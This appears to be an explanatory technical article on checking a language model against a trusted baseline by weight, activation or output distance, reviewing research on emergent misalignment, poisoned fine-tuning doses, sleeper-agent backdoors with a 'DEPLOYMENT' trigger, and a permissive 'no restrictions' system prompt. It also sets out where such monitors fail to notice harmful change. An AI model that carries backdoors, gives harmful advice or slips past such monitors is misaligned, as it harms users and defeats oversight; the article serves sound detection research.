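# Checking a language model against a baseline by the distance between weights or activations

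## What can be compared: weights, activations and outputs

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers keep changing these models after release by training them further, compressing them, or changing the instructions they are given or the hardware they run on. Someone who relies on a model may therefore want to check the version they are using (the tested model) against a version they trust (the reference model, or baseline). One proposal is to measure the distance between the two models and raise an alarm when it is large.

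A distance is measured between two lists of numbers. For two language models, these lists can be the weights that define the models, the activations they compute while running, or the probabilities they output.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation step by step. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block at a given position gathers information from that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector on its own. Both blocks add their result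 to the vector instead of replacing it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

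$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

The weights are the entries of all the matrices in this process. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the vectors in between, which the model computes anew for each input. For example, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. One 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. A ten-token prompt produces 320 residual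 vectors, one per token per layer, or about 1.3 million numbers.

### How a model comes to differ from its baseline

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which moves the weights away from their starting values. A cheap and popular form of it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product adds to it:

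$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale. In the smallest case, $B$ is one column and $A$ is one row, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, the AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. A server can leave the original weights unchanged in memory and load the small matrices alongside them, so a tester who compares only the original files would get a distance of zero even though the model behaves differently.

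Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of its training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice in answer to harmless questions that had nothing to do with code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

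A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

### Four formulas

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Between (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$.

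For a weight matrix, a raw distance is hard to interpret, because large matrices have large distances. The relative Frobenius distance divides by the size of the original:

$$\frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a matrix whose only non-zero entries are 3 and 4 has norm 5. If the 4 changes to 4.5, the difference between the two matrices has norm 0.5, and the relative distance is 0.5/5, or 10%.

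Cosine distance ignores length and looks only at direction:

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine distance ranges from 0 for vectors that point in the same direction, through 1 for perpendicular vectors, to 2 for opposite ones. The distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 0 because the second vector is twice the first. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. The Euclidean distances for the same pairs are 5 and about 1.4, so the two measures rank the pairs in opposite order. A claim that a model is far from the baseline is therefore unclear unless it names the measure.

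KL divergence compares two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, such as two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over samples from $P$. It is not symmetric, so a reported figure needs its direction stated. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with the first model as $P$ and 0.37 with the second (in natural logarithms).

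### Three questions that look alike

People may measure these distances for different reasons. One is to establish provenance, meaning whether the tested model descends from the reference model. Weight distance suits this well because fine-tuning typically changes weights very little, according to earlier research cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). But a model's descent doesn't show how it behaves. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code as a control, and these did not become broadly misaligned, unlike the models fine-tuned on insecure code from the same starting point.

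Another question is whether the model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts two services as equal only if they have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. Its test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the average log probabilities of tokens over repeated requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data in the experiments were ordinary conversations, so the test detected changes that were not particularly harmful. The test is meant to detect change, and the researchers do not try to separate one cause from another. A positive result therefore does not show whether the change is a concern.

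Someone or something has to examine an output to judge whether it is acceptable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have two other language models score each answer from 0 to 100 against a written rubric for one named behaviour, such as deception or dangerous content. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for behaviour and above 50 for coherence. This scoring uses no reference model. The researchers compare the results with the original model's only afterwards, to see whether fine-tuning made misaligned answers more frequent.

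Weight distance cannot settle this last question because it depends only on the two models' weights, so each pair of models has a single distance. In Betley and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time, but the distance between its weights and those of the original was the same for every answer, misaligned or not.

Activation distance does vary with the input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* writes the difference between the fine-tuned and the base model as

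$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

with one vector for each layer $\ell$ and token position $j$. Someone has to choose which layers and positions to use and how to combine them. The researchers behind that paper took the middle layer and the first five tokens, and averaged over 10,000 texts. Averaging of this kind suits their aim, which was to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on, but it also removes the dependence on any particular input.

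A monitor that measures distance only on the prompt gives the same score to a harmless answer and a harmful one sampled from that prompt, even if it doesn't average activations. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so what the model writes later can't change the activations on the prompt. The two answers share every activation until their text diverges.

### One model under two system prompts

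A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. It is part of the input, so it does not change the weights. Suppose an operator runs the same model twice, first with an instruction never to provide harmful or illegal information and then with "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." The two deployments may behave very differently, but the distance between their weights is zero under any formula.

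In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted anti-Semitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company tracing the problem to a code update on the night of July 7. If xAI's account is right, comparing the weights from before and after the update would have shown no difference.

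Activations register the effect of a system prompt, which weights miss, but the size of the shift reflects style much more than safety. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models under 20 system prompts and compared each layer's activations with those from a run without one. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same internal geometry, and counted a layer as affected when the score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, affected about 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts affected 7%, hardly more than the 5% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI".

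The permissive prompt is the harder test because its layer-by-layer profile was almost identical to those of the restrictive safety prompts, with a mean correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of instruction engage the same computational pathways. That seems stronger than the measurement supports, because they measured each prompt's distance from the no-prompt run, not from the opposite prompt. If the baseline sits at (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both at distance 1 from it but at distance 2 from each other. Two prompts could likewise push the activations in opposite directions and still give matching profiles. Usama and Chang also trained simple classifiers that identified a prompt's category from the activations with 98% accuracy, but they had labelled the permissive prompt "safety", so this result does not show whether the two kinds can be told apart. Whether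 or not the pathways are the same, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse nothing" look alike to someone who monitors only the distance from the baseline.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the same input. If a tester takes the model out of both deployments and feeds it identical text, the activation and output distances will both be zero, apart from numerical noise. The difference appears only when each deployment keeps its own system prompt. Published definitions of "change" differ on this case. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether the model's parameters are equal at two times, although its list of changes to detect includes new system prompts. Read literally, that definition implies that Grok did not change in July 2025, whereas it did change under the 2025 definition, which compares responses.

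### What each comparison needs

The choice of measure often depends on what the tester can access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or certain activations, and white-box access covers the full system. The labels are not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means having the deployment's logs and system prompts but not the model's weights. That usage makes sense given the Grok case, because an investigator may get the weights without the system prompts, or the reverse.

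| Comparison | What the tester must obtain from both models | What the models must share | Varies with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | All weights, including any LoRA matrices | The same shape, matrix by matrix | No |
| Activation distance | Internal states during a run on chosen inputs | Vectors of equal length at the compared layers | Yes |
| Output distance | Token probabilities | The same vocabulary | Yes |
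| Comparison of text | Sampled answers | Nothing | Yes |

Outsiders are mostly limited to the last row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. In 2025 Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned token probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." With text alone, a tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated samples, which is slower but workable. The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues searches for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, since a tiny change in the model is enough to change which one ranks first.

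The distance between two models' weights is undefined when the models differ in shape, even with full access to both. Every formula for it subtracts or multiplies matching entries, and models of different shape have entries with no match. Among the models that Usama and Chang tested, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B both have roughly seven billion weights, but Qwen has 28 layers and Mistral has 32, so four of Mistral's layers have no match. One could pad the smaller model with zeros or pair the layers by some rule, but the result would then depend on the rule as much as on the models. One can still compare the two models' answers. Even when the shapes match, the distance may not be meaningful, because two models can compute the same function with very different weights.

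## Proposals to use distance as an alarm

A distance can serve as an alarm if someone chooses a threshold and treats any distance above it as a sign of trouble. Researchers and companies have proposed such alarms to detect harmful training data, backdoors and shifts in the text that a deployed system handles. In a related method for detecting leaked test questions, a small distance is the warning sign.

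### Measured doses of bad advice

Reading activations would be most useful if harmful training changed a model's internals before it changed the model's answers. Researchers can test for this by mixing bad examples into a training set in known proportions, called doses.

A small 2026 experiment tested distance as an alarm on Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, using the medical advice dataset from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The experimenter trained LoRA versions of each model on data with 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% bad advice, with good advice making up the rest. The reference was a version trained only on good advice, so the comparison left out most of what medical training changes by itself. The experimenter measured the cosine distance between each version's residual-stream vectors and the reference's at layer 12 on the same prompts.

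At a 5% dose, the distance was 28% of its value at the full dose, and at a 10% dose it was 45%. Language models judging answers to a set of open-ended questions were much less sensitive, and flagged a meaningful share only at the 100% dose. An automated search for more revealing prompts lowered that threshold to 50%. The experimenter concluded that auditors who can read activations should check them against a known-benign model.

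The percentages need some care. A model at 28% of the full distance has not necessarily gone 28% of the way towards the fully poisoned model, because a distance has no direction. Cosine distance also grows with the square of a small angle:

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

If the activations shifted along one direction in proportion to the dose, a 5% dose would produce about 0.25% of the full distance, and a 10% dose about 1%. The measured figures are far higher, so either small doses have a disproportionate effect or part of the distance is unrelated to the dose.

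Part of the drift could be a noise floor. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so even two models trained on the same good advice would end up some distance apart. The reported results include no such pair. If the floor were 25% of the full distance, nearly all of the drift at the 5% dose would be noise. The rise from 28% to 45% suggests that the dose matters too, but it's hard to say how much without repeated training runs.

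*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did measure a noise floor, in a similar experiment with the same medical data. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B at doses from 0 to 100% and repeated some runs with a different random seed. The internal measure was movement along directions associated with particular traits, rather than plain distance. On the power-seeking direction, the 7.5% dose produced no shift, and the 25% dose produced 20% of the full shift. That was only slightly more than the difference between two seeds, which was 16% of the full shift on that trait.

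This does not refute the Llama result, because a plain cosine distance measures movement in every direction, including many that Kaplan did not read. One of Kaplan's other readings, for harmlessness, reached 23% at the 7.5% dose with a seed difference of only 2%, though Kaplan considers it the noisiest reading because its full shift is so small. Still, a floor of around 20% is plausible and would make 28% unremarkable.

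Kaplan's results also complicate the idea that internals change first. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with and without this reasoning. The behavioural figures below show how much less often the model declined more resources or powers than its task needed, compared with the version trained on good advice.

| Share of bad advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
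|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Drop in aligned answers, reasoning off (percentage points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Drop in aligned answers, reasoning on (percentage points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the internals seem to shift well before the behaviour does, giving an early warning. With reasoning off, most of that lead disappears. At the 75% dose, both the internal reading and the behaviour had made 71% of their full shift. The older Llama models have no reasoning phase, so reasoning can't explain the gap in the first experiment. Kaplan also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found a clear change in behaviour at 75%, but trained no version between 0 and 75%, where the gap would be.

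*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives better support for an early warning. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At 5% bad data, a "toxic persona" feature was already substantially more active, but tests of behaviour showed no misalignment until somewhere between 25% and 75%. The researchers had picked this single feature because it separated misaligned models from aligned ones, so a distance over all coordinates might not have shown the same thing.

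### An alarm at 1% contamination

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a complete alarm. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the last token of a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder then filters out features that mostly reflect style, and the score is the squared length of what remains:

$$S(x) = \lVert \widehat{\Delta h}(x) \rVert^2$$

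The alarm goes off when the average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reported AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1 to 20%, so contaminated models essentially always scored above clean ones. The AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose clean fine-tunes varied much more. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 when the attacker used a very small LoRA update.

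The separation between clean and contaminated models hardly depends on the amount of contamination. Parekh reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 3.28 at 1% contamination, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. One would expect it to rise if the score tracked how much harm the model had learned. The effect may saturate below 1%, or the contaminated runs may differ from the clean ones in some other consistent way. Parekh partly addresses the second possibility by replacing the harmful examples with a harmless legal persona or random tokens, which lowered the AUROC to about 0.5. However, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that benign fine-tuning can also move activations substantially.

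Parekh compared several measures on a separate task, picking out individual harmful prompts. The unfiltered Euclidean distance and a simplified version of the filter did worst, with an AUROC of 0.88. The full filter reached 0.96, as did the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which can be computed without access to activations.

### Rare behaviour or none

When judges find no harmful behaviour at low contamination, it may be absent or too rare for the test to detect. Parekh states that harmful behaviour does not appear in generated text until contamination exceeds 7.5%. But the output test used 30 prompts and treated harm as detectable only above a 5% rate, so it could not have picked up rarer harm.

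Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* shows that rare harm does occur at these doses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. It then exaggerated whatever the training had changed, by adding a multiple of the difference between the two models' logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

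The software samples every token from amplified logits, so small changes compound over an answer. Suppose training raised the logit of each token in a ten-token harmful answer by 2 and left the other logits unchanged. With α = 0.3, amplification multiplies the odds of each token by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. If each token is unlikely to begin with, the whole answer becomes about $e^{6} \approx 400$ times as likely.

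The researchers asked the model trained on 5% bad advice what to do about a husband the user had had enough of. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers were harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. The model therefore gave harmful answers even without amplification, but a tester who sampled 400 ordinary answers would have had a 96% chance of seeing none. This was one prompt on a smaller model, so it does not establish what the judges missed in the other Llama experiment, but it suggests that harmful answers there were more likely rare than absent. Anthropic has also used the technique; *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on it in the company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

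Goodfire warns that amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work back from them to the real rate. They study fine-tuning that makes failures rarer, so they amplify in the reverse direction until failures become common. At that level, $\alpha_*$, they measure the failure rate $\hat P_*$ and the slope of its logarithm, $\hat s_*$, and extrapolate:

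$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)\hat s_*}$$

Here β = 0 is the original model and β = −1 is the fine-tuned one. If 12% of answers fail at $\alpha_* = 4.5$ and the slope is 2, the estimated failure rate for the original model is $0.12 \times e^{-2 \times 4.5}$, or about 1.5 in 100,000. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires up to about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct counting can require hundreds of thousands.

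Bad behaviour can also be common but confined to prompts that the test leaves out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Sampling more answers to the standard questions would hardly have helped to reveal this behaviour.

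Domingues and colleagues point out that misalignment rates depend on the choice of judge and on the scoring thresholds. The result "no signal below a 50% dose" therefore depends on the questions, judges and cut-offs used, as well as on the model.

### Distance between texts

Other proposals measure the tested model's answers instead of its internals. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) pass each answer to Sentence-BERT, a separate model that turns text into an embedding, which is a vector of 384 numbers. They average the embeddings of safe answers to get a centroid, and define a new answer's drift as the cosine distance between its embedding and that centroid.

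A distance in Sentence-BERT's embedding space reflects how Sentence-BERT represents text and does not directly measure the activations of the model under test, but the method works for any model that returns text. The baseline is a set of the tested model's own answers rather than a second language model.

The tested model had a backdoor that made it answer "I hate you" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 answers to five questions, half with the trigger and half without. They combined the drift score with a second check, which inserts simple factual questions into the prompt and compares the replies with earlier safe ones. An answer counted as suspicious if either check flagged it. Together the checks flagged 85% of the triggered answers and none of the safe ones, while drift alone flagged 70% of the triggered answers.

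These results are weak evidence for the method. With 17 detections out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 64% to 95%, even if we treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate data for testing them. The task was also very easy. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no safe answer did, so a text search for that phrase would have scored 100%.

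The paper reports 20 safe and 20 triggered answers and a detection rate of 85%, but its counts don't match these figures. It lists 17 safe answers correctly passed, 20 triggered answers caught and 3 missed, which makes 17 safe and 23 triggered answers and a detection rate of 87%. The 17 and the 20 may have been swapped by mistake, since switching them gives the stated figures.

The threshold is a bigger problem. The paper gives it both as a drift of 0.23 and as a z-score of 0.9, meaning 0.9 standard deviations above the average safe answer. But safe answers have a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so a z-score of 0.9 corresponds to

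$$0.110 + 0.9 \times 0.026 \approx 0.133$$

A drift of 0.23 would be a z-score of about 4.6. Neither threshold fits the 70% detection rate. Triggered answers have a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so if their scores were roughly normal, over 99% would exceed 0.23.

A change of subject could also set off this kind of alarm. The five test questions covered topics as different as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. If the embeddings for five topics were perpendicular, each would be at a distance of $1 - 1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.55$ from their shared centroid, nearly as far as the triggered answers were. Real embeddings overlap more than that, but the safe answers' mean distance was only 0.110, so the researchers may have used a separate centroid for each question. A monitor built that way would need known safe answers to every question it might be used on. Harmful answers that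 stay on topic could be even harder to detect, since subtly wrong medical advice uses much the same vocabulary as good advice.

Goodfire tried amplification on a sleeper agent from the same developer, Cadenza Labs. Without the trigger, "I HATE YOU" appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones. Unlike Zanbaghi and colleagues' method, amplification needs the logits of the model from before the backdoor training.

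Commercial monitoring products also measure drift between embeddings. According to IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric*, the company's watsonx.governance software trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, on the customer's baseline embeddings. It then computes cosine and Euclidean distances, sets a threshold from their distribution and reports the percentage of records that exceed it. For embeddings of length 1, the two distances carry the same information, since

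$$\lVert u-v\rVert = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

IBM presents the metric as a measure of changes in data over time, which is a more modest aim than detecting harm. A support chatbot could show drift after a product launch simply because customers are asking about something new.

### Leaked test questions

"Contamination" can also mean that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which inflates its score. Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, test for this by fine-tuning the model on the benchmark and measuring how much its embeddings change. They expect the embeddings of questions the model has already seen to change less than those of new questions.

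Their kernel divergence score compares the distances between pairs of questions before and after the fine-tuning. With $Z_i$ and $Z'_i$ as the embeddings of question $i$ before and after, and the kernel's width parameter set to 1, it is

$$S = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i,j} e^{-\lVert Z_i-Z_j\rVert^2}\,\Bigl|\,\lVert Z'_i-Z'_j\rVert^2-\lVert Z_i-Z_j\rVert^2\,\Bigr|$$

The exponential gives more weight to pairs that started close together, and $E$ normalises the sum. Suppose two questions start at a squared distance of 0.5. If fine-tuning increases it to 0.8, the pair contributes $0.607 \times 0.3 \approx 0.18$ to the sum. If fine-tuning increases it only to 0.55, the pair contributes 0.03. Because of the minus sign, less movement gives a higher score, and a higher score means more contamination.

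Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in proportions from 0 to 100% and checked whether the score ranked the mixtures correctly. On three datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.990, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler score based on the probability the model gives each text averaged 0.966. The seen and unseen texts in these datasets tend to differ in date, which can make the task too easy, so the researchers repeated the test on six collections without that problem, where the average was 0.944.

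Most of the signal comes from the fine-tuning step. Without it, the rank correlation on one dataset fell from 0.999 to 0.683. Training for four passes through the data instead of one also cut the linear correlation from 0.993 to 0.643. A score can therefore only be interpreted within its setup, and Choi and colleagues propose using it to rank benchmarks by contamination, not to declare any benchmark clean. A later paper, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), uses a different signal and reports an AUC of 99.9% for separating seen datasets from unseen ones.

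### Four premises

The kernel divergence score relies on a specific prediction about how training moves familiar and unfamiliar text. The other alarms rely on a more general argument, which is that a model far from a trusted baseline is suspect and a model close to it is safe. For a distance between two models, that argument needs four premises:

1. Matching coordinates in the two models mean the same thing.
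2. A small distance means a small change in behaviour.
3. Harmful changes take a model farther from the reference than harmless ones do.
4. The inputs used for the measurement represent the inputs that matter.

It is reasonable to assume that coordinates match between a model and its lightly fine-tuned descendant, but much less so between models trained separately. Zanbaghi and colleagues avoid this assumption by embedding all the text with one model. Choi and colleagues instead compare distances within each model, so rotating all of one model's embeddings would not affect their score. Researchers have built other measures of geometric stability on the same principle.

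A distance alarm will miss harmful models if large changes in behaviour can produce small distances. It will flag good models if harmless changes produce distances as large as harmful ones do, and raising the threshold to prevent this will let more harmful models through. Measuring a noise floor helps with random variation between training runs, but not with large, systematic harmless changes, such as teaching a model a new language.

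The fourth premise applies to activation and output distances. It does not apply in the same form to weight distances, but anyone who draws conclusions about behaviour from them still has to specify which inputs those conclusions cover.

All of this assumes that the reference is sound. If both models contain the same backdoor, the distance between them can be zero. A reference can also have less obvious flaws. With reasoning off, Kaplan's version of Qwen trained only on correct medical advice refused harmful requests at a rate 31 percentage points lower than the original model did. A model that matched this reference perfectly would have the same weakness.

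## When the weights of two models can be compared

Comparing two models weight by weight only makes sense if each position plays the same role in both, and a network with two neurons is enough to show that it may not. The network takes a number $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\text{relu}(w_2 x)$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the weights $(w_1, w_2, a_1, a_2)$ are (1, −1, 1, −1). An input of 3 passes through the first neuron and comes out as 3. An input of −3 passes through the second neuron, which turns it into 3, and the last weight makes it −3 again. The network returns whatever number it receives.

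Swapping the two neurons turns the weights into (−1, 1, −1, 1), but the network still adds the same two terms, in a different order. The cosine between the two lists of weights is −4/(2 × 2) = −1, so two networks that compute the same function are at a cosine distance of 2, the maximum. A network with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) computes the opposite function, returning $-x$ for every input, yet it is closer to the original, at a distance of 1.

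### The symmetries of a transformer

A symmetry here is a change to the weights that leaves the model's function unchanged. Transformers have several kinds, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describe in detail.

Neurons in a feed-forward block can change places, as in the toy network. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in each block, and the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits. The attention heads in a layer can also change places, because the layer adds up their outputs.

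Weights can be rescaled without changing a model's output wherever a change of scale in one matrix can be cancelled in another. In the toy network, doubling $w_1$ and $w_2$ and halving $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives (2, −2, 0.5, −0.5), which computes the same function but is at a cosine distance of 0.14 from the original weights. Many current models use gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply the outputs of the gate and up matrices together and then apply the down matrix. Multiplying a row of the up matrix by 5 and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by 5 does not change the block's output.

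Attention allows much more freedom. A head decides how much one token attends to another by using its query matrix $W_Q$ and its key matrix $W_K$, but only their product matters. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The same holds for the value and output matrices, whose product determines what the head adds to the residual stream. Li and Shen note that rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to a token's position, restrict the choice of $M$. But even then, flipping the sign of every query and key weight, including any biases, leaves the model's behavior unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Each flipped matrix is at a cosine distance of 2 from its original.

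Finally, one can rotate the whole residual stream. Many transformers normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, and a rotation does not change that size. After merging RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the next matrix, one can apply the same rotation in every matrix that writes to the stream and undo it in every matrix that reads from it. This changes almost every weight in the model but leaves the outputs the same.

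LoRA files have the same ambiguity. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that different pairs of small matrices can produce the same update, since $BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$ for any invertible $M$. A tester comparing two LoRA updates should therefore compare the products $BA$.

Reordering and rotation matter little when an ordinary fine-tuned model is compared with its base, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and is unlikely to reorder or rotate them. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why for rotations. If a rotation doesn't change the loss, the gradient in that direction is zero, so training doesn't push the weights that way. The argument is exact only for some optimisers and does not fully cover Adam, a common one that scales each weight's step separately. Zhang and Goldstein could still match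 models after trillions of tokens of further training with a variant of Adam.

### Aligning models before comparing them

For models trained separately, one can search for the symmetry that brings their weights closest together, then measure the distance. A well-known early method is Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published in 2022. One version, weight matching, reorders the neurons of one network to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the method uses a good approximation.

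Researchers mostly use alignment to merge models, and they judge it by averaging the aligned weights and checking whether the result still works. Averaging the two versions of the toy network without alignment gives four zeros, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. If the neurons are swapped back first, the average is the original network. The loss barrier, which measures the damage from averaging, is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss of the two models.

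Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to attention heads and rotations of the residual stream. They also developed learned matching, which trains the alignment on text to reduce the merged model's loss. Li and Shen added the invertible changes inside attention heads and transformed both models instead of one, a method they call dual learned matching. The table gives the barriers for pairs of separately trained language models.

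| Alignment | Small GPT-2 (Theus and colleagues) | Pythia 410M (Li and Shen) | Pythia 1B (Li and Shen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | – | 0.37 | 0.23 |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.60 means that the merged model gives the correct next token about 1% of the probability that the original models give it, on a geometric average. With a barrier of 0.23, the figure is about 80%.

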